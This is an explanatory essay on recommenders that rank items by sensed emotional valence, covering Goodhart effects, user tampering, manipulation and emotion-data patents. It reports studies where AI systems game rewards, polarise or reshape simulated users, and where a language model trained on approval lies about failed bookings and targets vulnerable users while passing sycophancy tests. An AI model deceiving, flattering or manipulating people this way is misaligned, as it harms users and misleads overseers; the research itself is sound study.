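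Skalse and colleagues give a proof that any finite set of policies has a safe proxy of this kind, provided that at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the proof by adding a condition. If each policy is plotted by how often it is expected to take each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line. Neither version shows that a valence estimate would be such a proxy.

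*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the argument to systems that plan ahead. Such a system needs a model of how each item will change a person's state, and an error in that model can make it rank the worse of two policies higher, even if the sensor is perfect. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. For a weaker standard of safety, it derives a limit on how far ahead a system can safely plan. A planner that predicts a listener's mood ten songs ahead therefore has a source of error that better sensors cannot remove.

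The theorems show that bad pairs of policies exist, not that a system will move from the better one to the worse. Skalse and colleagues stress this and call their definition arguably too strict. They also describe a 2022 study in which Alexander Pan and others deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine settings and found harmful optimisation in five. In some experiments, the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept improving. A valence-ranked service could likewise pass its early trials and fail later.

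### Shrinking estimates and combining sensors

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, considers some forms of the problem unavoidable because of what metrics are, so remedies can only reduce the harm. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest that regressional Goodhart is the easiest form to deal with, using Bayesian statistics. The method shrinks each estimate towards the average, and shrinks it more when there is less evidence. With a correlation of 0.5, the error in one reading has three times the variance of the feeling itself. If the average song is set at 0, the best prediction after n readings is:

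predicted feeling = average reading × n / (n + 3)

With shrinkage, a song with one reading of 2.0 gets a prediction of 0.5, while a song with 12 readings that average 1.0 gets 0.8. Without it, the system would have played the first song because of one lucky reading. But when every song has the same number of readings, shrinkage lowers every prediction by the same proportion, which makes the predictions more accurate without changing the ranking.

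The formula assumes that errors differ from one reading to the next. If viewers smile politely at a comedy but feel no pleasure, and the smiles add 3 to every reading, the formula shrinks a single reading of 3 to 0.75 but shrinks the average of 12 such readings only to 2.4. The estimate therefore becomes less accurate as the system collects more readings.

Combining sensors helps if they make different mistakes. In the example of 1,000 songs, averaging two equally good sensors with unrelated errors raises the correlation with the listener's feeling from 0.5 to 0.63. Without any special songs, her expected feeling from the top song rises from 1.6 to about 2.0. If the ten special songs raise only one sensor's reading, her expected feeling is roughly 1.5, compared with 0.8 using that sensor alone. If they raise both readings, it is about 1.0.

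A useful second sensor would therefore have different weaknesses from the first, but the obvious pairs often share some. Dancing disturbs both a pulse sensor and an EEG headband, and a smile can change both a camera's reading and the electrical noise at the forehead. Manheim and Garrabrant note that using several metrics leads to similar dynamics to using one. The system will favour items that score well on the combination, including any that raise all the readings for reasons other than positive emotion.

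### Asking people again

Self-reports can reveal an error that all the sensors share, as long as the service asks about the items it recommends first. In the example, only 1 in 100 songs is misleading, so 100 reports on songs drawn at random from the catalogue would include about one misleading song. Among the songs the system recommends first, about 97 in 100 would be misleading.

The reports also have to be recent. Those collected before launch describe the songs people played then, which may include few of the songs the new ranking promotes. When a misleading song ranks first with a reading of 4.5, the system predicts a feeling of about 2.3, but the true average is about 0.8. If individual reports typically differ from the prediction by 1.3 for ordinary reasons, the average of nine has a standard error of about 0.4, so nine reports would be enough to show the gap of 1.5 clearly.

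The service could then correct the estimate for that song, but another misleading song would probably take its place. After ten such corrections, expected feeling would return to about 1.6. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, with its own method of correcting a reward with feedback, a policy that is optimal for the corrected reward does at least as well on the true goal as a reference policy. For a recommender, the reference could be the ordinary ranking it replaces, so a guarantee of this kind would ensure that the new system is no worse than the old one, but not that it is the best possible.

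Self-reports can also become a flawed target if the service trains directly on them, because they depend on mood. Keeping some reports out of training and asking for reports at random times would preserve an independent check.

### Limiting the search and capping the reward

Demski and Garrabrant trace extremal Goodhart to optimising too hard, which suggests optimising less. Instead of always playing the song with the highest reading, the system could choose at random from the top 50. It could also cap the readings at 2, so that every song above that counts as equally good, and choose among those at random. The table gives the listener's expected feeling under each rule.

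| Rule | No misleading songs | Ten misleading songs | Ten misleading songs that lower her feeling by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the top song | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Pick at random from the top 50 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cap readings at 2, then pick at random | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Both limits make the recommendations considerably worse if the measure is sound. They help little if the misleading songs are harmless, and much more if those songs are unpleasant. They are best seen as insurance, and a designer has to judge how likely the misleading songs are and how bad they would be.

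*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. A policy trained on the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. For a recommender, the base policy could be its ordinary ranking. Designers could keep a ranking trained on the proxy close to the ordinary one, where they have measured the correlation, and use self-reports to check that people do not feel worse.

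A different idea is to cap the total reward a system can get from good feelings over a whole session, so that exploiting the measure should eventually bring no further reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, November 2026) tested this with software agents in simple grid worlds. In the main task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also had three artificial needs that grew over time: to explore, to grasp objects and to open doors. Each need was a number between 0 and 1, and the "drive" was the sum of their squares. The agent received a reward when the drive fell and a penalty when it rose.

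An agent can earn only a limited total of this reward. If the drive falls from 0.75 to 0.50 and then to 0.20, the agent earns 0.25 and then 0.30. The total, 0.55, equals the starting drive minus the final one. Since the drive cannot go below zero, an agent that starts at 0.75 can never earn more than 0.75 in total, however often it creates needs and relieves them.

Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that instantly reset all their needs to zero. The agents learned the main task in 2 of 80 training runs with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They learned a second task in 0 of 20 runs with it and 20 of 20 without it. Agents that had the action kept their needs low and earned almost all the reward available from relief, but did not finish the task. They would have earned more by finishing, because every one of 200 sampled layouts of each task had a successful route worth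 at least 1.46, while an agent that failed could earn at most 0.75.

The cap removed the incentive to abandon the task, but the agents still failed. Metoyer cautions against saying that they learned to exploit the signal, because their choices stayed close to random and, in some settings, they pressed the reset less often than they would have by chance. It is safer to say that they never learned the task. Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that even a near-random agent could keep its needs low with occasional resets, and that this frequent, easy reward outweighed the rare reward for reaching the goal.

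In one version of the main task, agents with no relief signal succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the signal raised this to 20, but adding both the signal and the reset action lowered it to 1. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in all 20 runs, which Metoyer had not predicted, while a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only three. The experiments used one learning method and two small tasks, so other learning methods might produce different results.

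For a recommender that only picks items, the nearest equivalent of a reset button would be a clip that reliably brings the valence reading back to a comfortable level, whatever is bothering the person. If the system could get most of its capped reward from such clips, it might never learn which items help her more. A penalty for repeating the same kind of item might prevent that, but it would also apply when she wants to hear a song again.

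## How the system could change the user to raise its score

Most of the failures described so far depend on readings that differ from what people feel. Even if a sensor measured valence perfectly, a system that plans ahead could raise its score by changing the user so that later items please her more easily. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the score rises when she feels more pleasant, whether the system has found better items for her or made her easier to satisfy.

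### The path through the user

A recommendation can lead to a reward in two ways:

recommendation → feeling during the item → reward

recommendation → later tastes, habits and mood → feeling during later items → reward

Designers who reward pleasant feelings intend the system to raise its score by recommending things the user enjoys. If what people watch or hear affects what they enjoy later, the system could also raise its score by changing the user's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, draw such paths as causal influence diagrams, in which arrows lead from a system's decisions to its reward. If one path runs through the user's preferences, and changing them would increase the reward, a system that learns well enough may discover how to change them. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering.

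A system can raise its total score by changing a listener's taste, as a hypothetical example shows. An evening of varied music gives the listener an average valence of 0.4, and an evening of one repetitive style gives her 0.2. After three repetitive evenings she is used to the style, and each later one gives her 0.6. Over six evenings, both plans total 2.4. Over ten, the repetitive plan totals 4.8 and the varied one 4.0, so a system that maximises the ten-evening total chooses repetition. She does enjoy the later repetitive evenings more, so even a perfect sensor would record the higher valence.

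In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version for a simplified person with two possible sets of preferences. The system can switch the person from the first set to the second but not back. If the second set allows a higher average reward in the long run, every optimal policy makes the switch once the system plans far enough ahead.

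In user tampering, the system changes the person and leaves the program that turns valence into reward as its designers wrote it. This differs from the reward tampering that Everitt and colleagues describe, so most remedies for reward tampering don't carry over. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that several of these remedies assume the hidden quantity leaves no trace in the data the system receives next, but a recommender's data consist largely of such traces.

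*Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) warns that rewarding engagement can create feedback loops in which emotionally provocative content dominates, because such systems neglect users' satisfaction and emotional stability. Rewarding measured positive emotion instead would discourage content that upsets people, but the system would still gain from any lasting change that made them easier to please.

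### Polarising simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested their idea on simulated readers of political news. The system made 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and its reward depended on clicks. Each of the five readers had a starting probability of clicking on each source. For the strongly left-wing reader, it was 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for each of the others. An article from the opposing side made readers more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. They loosely modelled this polarising effect on studies of social media.

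The researchers trained the system with Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each choice in each situation. They then ran the trained policy 10,000 times with each reader. With left-wing readers, it spent most of the first quarter testing how they responded to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. By the second half these readers had become more left-wing, and it showed them left-wing articles.

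Showing the strongly left-wing reader a right-wing article at first lost 0.3 expected clicks, but a series of them could raise the chance of a click on every later left-wing article by up to 0.35. The policy did the reverse with right-wing readers. It left the centrist reader alone because it had no useful way to polarise that reader. It followed the same pattern with four readers who were not in its training.

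A much simpler policy earned about as much reward by recommending the first ten articles at random and then keeping to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the polarising policy when a mostly harmless one was nearly as good. But the small difference also means that tampering brought little extra reward, even in a simulation designed to make it possible. The polarising effect was an assumption, so the experiment shows what a learning system may do if people react this way, but not how strongly they do.

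### Moving simulated tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated a more gradual change. They represented each user's preferences as an angle, and users engaged most with items at the same angle. All the users started near 130 degrees and, under a model from economics, drifted towards preferences they expected the system to serve well. Users chose more predictably when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

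The researchers compared a myopic policy, which maximises engagement with the next choice, with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. They valued the items users chose in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They trained penalised versions of both policies on all three values, weighted equally.

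| Policy | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced 31 percent more engagement than the myopic policy and drove users' preferences into one small region. The items users then chose had about zero value according to their initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced the reinforcement learning policy's engagement by about 30 percent, which a company would notice. The myopic policy also moved users towards one region, though less strongly.

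A real service cannot observe preferences directly, so the researchers also tried to infer them from recorded choices. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated interactions, then used it to train and evaluate new policies. The model correctly ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one. But it estimated the unpenalised policy's total across the three values at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36, so a company relying on it would have underestimated the damage.

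Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real users are more complicated than simulated ones. They also trained the penalised policies on the same values they used to evaluate them, which partly guaranteed a good result. Neither simulation involved valence or music.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a real platform, in which a temporary campaign to promote social good changed what people did. The recommender learned from this behaviour and altered the mix of categories in their feeds, and people stayed more engaged after the campaign ended. A recommender can therefore turn a temporary change in behaviour into a lasting one. The experiment is weaker evidence that recommenders change people's tastes, because this one may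 have found interests that people already had.

### Paying only for improvements

How a designer counts changes in feeling can add a much cruder incentive. If the reward is the change in valence, gains and losses offset each other over a session. A system that lowers a listener's valence from 0 to −0.5 and then raises it to 0.2 earns −0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2, the same as a system that raises it directly from 0 to 0.2.

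If only rises count, the first route earns 0.7 and the second still earns 0.2, so the system earns 0.5 more by making her miserable first. It could also earn 5 by lowering her valence by 0.5 and then restoring it, ten times over, although she would end where she began.

A designer could accidentally reward a system for improving someone's mood without penalising it for making the mood worse. The music system by Li and colleagues picks one song at a time, so it has no incentive to lower a listener's mood to make room for a later improvement. But if a service rewarded a planning system for the number of songs that improved a listener's mood, the system could raise its score by playing a depressing song so that the next one could improve the mood again. A designer who counted negative changes as zero, thinking that something like bad news from work had probably caused them, would create a similar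 incentive.

Measuring each session from its own starting point is another version of the mistake. If a listener opens the app at −0.1 and closes it at 0.2, the system scores 0.3. If something about the service left her feeling worse the next day, so that she opened the app at −0.4 and again closed it at 0.2, the system would score 0.6. The fall between sessions would not lower its score. Counting that fall would remove the incentive, but she would have to wear the sensor all day.

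Even when falls in the reading lower the score, discounting later rewards lets the system gain slightly from a rise followed by an equal fall. With a discount factor of 0.9, a rise from 0 to 0.5 and a fall back to 0 earn 0.5 − 0.45, or 0.05. The designer can prevent this by multiplying each new reading by the discount factor before subtracting the previous reading. After discounting, the two steps then earn 0.45 and −0.45, which sum to zero.

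### Narrower tastes, dependence and missing bad news

Researchers may have few working systems in which to look for such effects. In April 2026, Xu knew of no deployed music service that forecast how a listener's feelings would change and used the forecast to choose songs.

*Affective Music Recommendation* (2026) starts from a copy of a working service's ranking policy and retrains it in a simulator to improve a mix of predicted engagement, ratings, valence and arousal. It trains the policy offline on the grounds that trying unvalidated interventions on real listeners' emotions would be unethical. This protects listeners during training, but the deployed system could still raise its score by changing them. If the simulator reproduces how music changes people over time, the policy can learn to exploit those changes, and if it leaves them out, the developers will not see them before launch.

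The system could narrow people's tastes to whatever reliably pleases them. Suppose familiar pop songs always give a listener a valence of 0.4, while unfamiliar jazz gives her 0.9 half the time and −0.3 the other half, an average of 0.3. A system that maximises expected valence plays the pop, so she never finds out whether she would have come to love jazz after 20 more albums. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests that a recommender optimised for immediate enjoyment could favour short, fast, stimulating items, and that these might shorten people's attention spans. The 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues shows that preferences can narrow in a model, but whether ranking by valence would narrow people's preferences is conjecture.

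People could also come to depend on the system to manage their moods. Someone who always opens an app when she is upset may get less practice at calming herself or ringing a friend, and a system rewarded for improving mood within each session would score highest with users who feel bad without it. No experiment has tested this with a valence-ranked service. The Facebook and Instagram deactivation experiments are slight evidence against such dependence on ordinary feeds, since people who gave them up felt a little better on average, but those feeds were not designed to improve mood. Researchers could test the idea directly by giving users of a valence-ranked service random breaks and comparing their moods during the breaks with those of people who had never used it.

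The third effect, the avoidance of useful but unpleasant information, is the least speculative. Ranking by valence would put news about a failing hospital near the bottom even if the system optimised only for the next item. Over a longer period, the system could also make people less concerned about such news. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so she ends up content without changing her diet.

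### Is it manipulation if she asked for it?

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, concentrate on systems that manipulate people without their designers' intent, as opposed to companies that exploit users deliberately. They describe four elements of manipulation:

- Incentive: influencing the person increases the reward the system receives in training.
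- Intent: the system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve its objective. This separates a consistent strategy from an accident and implies nothing about consciousness.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- Harm: she would have been better off, on balance, without the system's action.

They do not combine these elements into a final definition, because researchers disagree about which are necessary and how to measure them. For example, asking people whether they noticed an influence can prompt them to answer yes.

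A listener presses a button marked "cheer me up" and hears songs chosen to raise her valence. The system has an incentive to change her mood by design, and it also has intent if it plans the sequence for its effect on her. But a program that orders maths exercises also has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless without one. The listener knows what the system is trying to do and has agreed to it, which in Carroll and colleagues' terms makes this persuasion. If it also does her no harm, only two of the four elements are present, incentive and intent.

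However, she asked only to feel better this evening. She did not ask the system to narrow her tastes, or to play a gloomy song first so that the next one would count as a larger improvement. If the system had learned to do either to increase its reward, without her knowledge and in a way that harmed her, all four elements would be present even though she pressed the button.

Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that people can be manipulated even when they know exactly how it works, and that what matters is whether they gave permission. On this view, a feed that openly ranked posts by users' happiness could still manipulate those who had never agreed to it. Carroll and colleagues would instead use "coercion" for influence that people know about but have not agreed to. Both groups accept the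 button and object to hidden changes in taste.

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, gives a more practical test. Influence may be acceptable if it serves the person's own goals, is transparent and allows informed refusal. The app could meet this test by explaining what it may change about the listener besides tonight's mood, and by letting the listener switch those changes off.

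### Language models trained for approval

The nearest evidence from real systems comes from language models, the software behind chatbots, because developers have trained some of them on users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, to earn positive feedback from users simulated by other language models.

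The model learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged drug use, theft and violence when users wanted encouragement. When a flight booking failed, it claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to put the user off travelling. It left out the harms of risky actions that users were considering, and it agreed with extreme political opinions.

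Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which only 2 percent of the simulated users gave positive feedback for harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while treating everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) were the same as before training. A valence-ranked service that checked only its users' average wellbeing could miss similar harm to a small group.

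The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model helped in some settings, but it backfired in the booking setting, where the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk people out of booking. When the researchers had a model trained on the therapy setting write out its reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

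OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. One of several changes in the update was an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

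Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, it did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A week-long trial of a valence-ranked service could go wrong in the same way if it measured only how good people felt.

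In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) later measured how such behaviour affects people. They tested 11 language models on posts about personal conflicts where an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more balanced one. On seven-point scales, those who used the sycophantic model ended up about one point more convinced that they were right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

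The title of that study claims more about dependence than its data support. Any good product can leave people willing to return after one conversation, and nobody followed the participants to see whether they came to need the model. The finding about conflicts is stronger, because real people preferred responses that made them less inclined to do something unpleasant but useful.

The analogy with a valence-ranked recommender is imperfect. A chatbot writes each answer for the person it is talking to and can lie to her, whereas a recommender usually has to choose among existing items. A user can also deliberately withhold a thumbs-up from an answer she enjoyed but doesn't trust, while her face and sweat glands respond involuntarily, so a valence reward may be easier to exploit. However, the readings are so noisy for any one person that a system might take a long time to learn who is susceptible.

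None of this work shows a system making people easier to please. Williams and colleagues' model exploited weaknesses that its simulated users already had, in conversations of one or two turns. When the researchers trained over as many as ten turns, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, which they attribute to unstable training. The language model experiments therefore support the claim that training on approval leads a model to exploit people's existing weaknesses, but the claim that training on valence would create new ones still rests on theory and simulation.

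### Looking less far ahead

If planning creates the incentive to change the user, one response is to stop the system from planning. A system that looks no more than five evenings ahead would have no reason to get the listener used to repetitive music, because the score gained in that time would not make up for the score lost. Carroll and colleagues agree that a shorter horizon rules out some kinds of influence and removes the incentive for others.

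But a system with a short horizon can also miss the harm its influence does. Clickbait gets an immediate click but gradually destroys people's trust in the service, so only a system with a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A valence system with a short horizon would have the same fault, as in the earlier choice between a prank video and a nature film. Williams and colleagues' model also learned to manipulate users with almost no planning.

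If a company retrains a myopic system every month and keeps the version with the best long-term results, it unintentionally favours any version that happens to change users in ways that improve those results. Carroll and colleagues mention this possibility in their paper on manipulation. Shortening the system's horizon would not remove this pressure, because the company would still be selecting for long-term results.

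### Limiting how far tastes can move

A second approach lets the system plan but limits how much it can change people. *Constructive Alignment* proposes one limit on the total change in a person's preferences and another on the change at each step. Suppose dance music makes up 40 percent of what a listener would choose for herself. A limit of two percentage points a week alone would let the system push that to 90 percent in 25 weeks. Adding a total limit of 20 points would stop it at 60 percent.

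Such limits need a baseline, because people's tastes also change by themselves. The 2022 simulation used the changes that random recommendations would cause as its baseline. Ashton and Franklin object that such a rule treats welcome and unwelcome changes alike, so it would penalise a service for helping someone come to enjoy opera, even if she had hoped to. The problem is worse for a system meant to improve mood. If a user is sliding into depression, her "natural" course is to enjoy less and less, and a policy that kept her close to that course would fail her. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that the right baseline depends on the context, and suggests that educational software might use a human tutor as its baseline.

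Using a person's initial preferences as the standard has a different weakness, because the person may hate getting what they wanted. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that served his initial preferences would make him a poet and keep him one even after he came to hate it.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose that designers mark some part of the situation as "delicate". Training then ignores any reward the system gains by changing that part. If the listener's tastes are marked as delicate, each repetitive evening scores 0.2, as it would if her tastes had not changed. Ten such evenings total 2.0, compared with 4.0 for varied music, so the system no longer has an incentive to change her tastes, though they could still change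 as a side effect.

Designers would have to decide exactly which parts of the user's state are delicate, meaning that the system should not be rewarded for changing them. Mood could not be delicate, because a recommender that targets valence is rewarded for improving it. Designers would therefore have to separate mood from the tastes and habits they want to leave alone, and a lasting change in how easily someone enjoys things could belong to either category.

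### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin suggest that recommenders consult users' meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film and wish she didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish she liked them. A recommender with this information could help her learn to like mushrooms and avoid recommending the film. It could also warn her before showing something likely to change her, much as film classifications warn viewers about content, or show her its estimate of her preferences so that she can correct it.

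*Recommended Selves* (2026) also supports asking users. It cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that observed choices cannot reveal people's preferences without other evidence, such as introspection and discussion. It also describes research on digital addiction in which 78 percent of participants set themselves binding limits and still used them in the final weeks, without any incentive. Many people evidently have wishes about their own habits and will act on them if they can.

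In their paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues suggest that Facebook could ask users how much time they would like to spend there next month and take the answer into account. A service that ranked by valence could likewise ask users whether they want to discover new music or to need the app less. Carroll and colleagues warn that some answers would conflict with the platform's own interests. Ashton and Franklin add that a system could also learn to change people's meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences), so that they would consent to whatever else it did.

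One safeguard is to ask the user about a change both before and after it happens, though the two answers may disagree. Alice would have objected at the start to losing interest in her health, but she approves once it has happened. Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a strict rule: a policy is acceptable only if it is at least as good as having no system at all, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have. In their example of a man who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would welcome them if they converted him, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

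## Who could misuse emotional data, and what the law forbids

A system trained on people's feelings may learn to exploit them without anyone intending it, but a company can also exploit them deliberately. The same valence estimate that helps an app find a song to cheer up a listener can help an advertiser reach her while she still feels low.

### Selling to a low mood

Suppose a music app detects a negative valence (−0.4) from a listener's headband at 11 p.m. The app can use that reading to choose a song to lift her mood, but it can also use it to advertise a dessert delivery, withhold a discount because she seems likely to pay full price, or show her a campaign message that works best on people who feel gloomy.

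The app can profit from a user's low mood and improve that mood on the same evening. In an invented example, she buys a dessert after 5 percent of the advertisements she sees in a low mood and 2 percent of those she sees otherwise, and each sale earns the app $10. Over 1,000 low evenings, showing the advertisement before a cheerful song earns $500, while showing it after the song, when her mood has recovered, earns $200. The extra $300 also gives the company a reason to delay the song a little. If the song works equally well in both cases, the company can earn that money and still truthfully publish a trial in which its users' moods improved.

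Poor sensors hinder the advertiser less than they hinder the listener. If her mood is low on half her evenings and the app's estimate is right 60 percent of the time, the app misjudges her on four evenings in ten, which makes it a bad guide to what she needs. But showing advertisements only when the app estimates that her mood is low would raise the purchase rate from 3.5 to 3.8 percent, about 9 percent more sales from the same number of advertisements.

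How much a low mood affects buying probably depends on the product. Fortune (2019) cites research by the ratings company Nielsen in which advertisements that provoked an emotional response increased sales volume by 23 percent. That finding concerns the content of the advertisements, not the mood people were already in.

Joseph Turow, a communication scholar, warns in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Can our devices learn about our state of mind* that companies could analyse people's voices to discover whether and when a particular person is worth persuading. Marketing executives he interviewed for The Conversation's *Shhhh, they’re listening* expected to be using voice profiling in their dealings with customers within a decade or so.

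### What companies have patented, and what they have sold

Patents show what a company has thought of and wants to keep others from copying, but many never become products. Some describe only uses meant to help the listener or viewer. For example, according to CE Pro's *Sonos's Really Interesting Patent App*, an application by the speaker maker Sonos describes a system that would use signs such as sweat, pulse and tone of voice to play music that helps a listener reach the emotional state she wants.

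Spotify applied for a patent in February 2018 and received it in January 2021. The patent, *Identification of taste attributes from an audio signal* (Hulaud, 2021), describes software that processes a person's voice and the background noise. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify’s latest invention monitors your speech, determines your emotional state* (2021), the software would infer a user's "emotional state, gender, age, or accent" from speech and recommend content accordingly. In April 2021, the digital rights group Access Now wrote to Spotify, arguing that recommendations based on emotional state would give the company dangerous power over its users. Spotify replied that it had never used the technology in any product and had no plans to. A coalition organised by Access Now then asked Spotify to promise publicly never to use, license or sell it, since a company can change its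 plans. When Engadget (2021) asked about this request, Spotify pointed to its earlier letter.

An Amazon patent, *Voice-based determination of physical and emotional characteristics of users*, comes closer to advertising. Its claims, as published by RPX, describe a speaker that tags a voice as, for example, excited and hoarse, and a server that uses both tags to target audio content. In an example from Techzine's *Amazon patents Alexa technology that analyzes voice for disease or depression*, Alexa detects a sore throat and offers to have cough syrup delivered within an hour. In 2019 Fortune relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Amazon was also planning a wearable whose emotion data would determine which advertisements and products people saw.

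Amazon sold a wearable that judged mood from the voice, but it did much less than that. According to The Hacker News (2026), the Halo band, launched in 2020, had a feature called Tone that told wearers how they came across during the day. Tone processed voice samples on the wearer's phone and then deleted them, but Senator Amy Klobuchar still pressed federal health regulators about it. The next model had no microphone, according to The Next Web's *Meta patented an AI system that listens to your voice all day* (2026), and Amazon ended the line in 2023 without citing privacy as the reason.

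The US patent office published Meta's patent application on 2 July 2026, though The Next Web wrongly describes it as a granted patent. The application describes glasses, a watch or another device that records the wearer's speech, sighs and laughter and estimates her emotions from them. The system would store each estimate with the time, her location and what she was doing. The Hacker News reports that some versions would also use data on her pupils, her blink rate, the posts she views or likes and how fast she switches between apps. One sample readout shows that a user sighs most often before bed.

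The filing describes all this as a way to coach people through workouts, but its three independent claims, which define the broadest rights Meta is seeking, cover emotional analysis without any coaching. 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* (2026) points out that Meta earns billions of dollars by targeting advertisements. Slashdot's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* (2026) reproduces Meta's reply that it often files patents on concepts it may never build. Large technology companies commonly do this, and Meta has announced no such product.

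The best-known report of a company studying low moods for advertisers involved posts and photos rather than sensors. In May 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* described a leaked document in which Facebook staff told an advertiser that the company could use this material to detect when teenagers felt insecure, worthless or in need of a confidence boost. Facebook called the report misleading and said that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used it to target advertisements. It also admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review.

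The document reportedly described how young people's feelings changed over a week. Even if Facebook's reply was entirely true, an advertiser who knew this pattern could run a campaign on the days when teenagers tend to feel worst, without data on any one of them.

### What people in Britain thought of the patents

It is hard to ask people about products that do not exist, so Bakir, Laffer and McStay (2023), in *Human-First, Please*, turned uses described in Amazon's and Spotify's patents into an interactive story and showed it to 46 adults in Britain. To avoid pushing people towards one answer, they drew on ContraVision, a technique that presents the same technology in both a good and a bad light.

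The researchers sorted the responses under four themes: usefulness, resignation, uneasy terms of engagement, and "human-first". So people could see some value in the technology but dislike its terms. Bakir and colleagues conclude that the usual policy criticisms apply to such systems, but that the most significant problems are alienation and the need to put people before the technology. With 46 participants, the study can show what kinds of reaction exist but not how common they are. The resignation matters because the law relies heavily on consent, and someone who thinks companies will take her data anyway may press "agree" without wanting to.

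### The headband app under the EU's AI Act

Suppose a company that also sells advertising runs the headband app in December 2026. The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. EEG counts as biometric data under the Act, which defines the term as personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, even if it could not identify that person.

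The company might argue that a valence estimate is a number and does not name an emotion. This argument looks weak, because the app uses the number to judge whether she feels good or bad, and the Act's preamble lists happiness, sadness and satisfaction among its examples of emotions. The company would have a better case with a music player like the one Janssen and colleagues built, because that player chose songs for their effect on skin temperature and did not infer a feeling.

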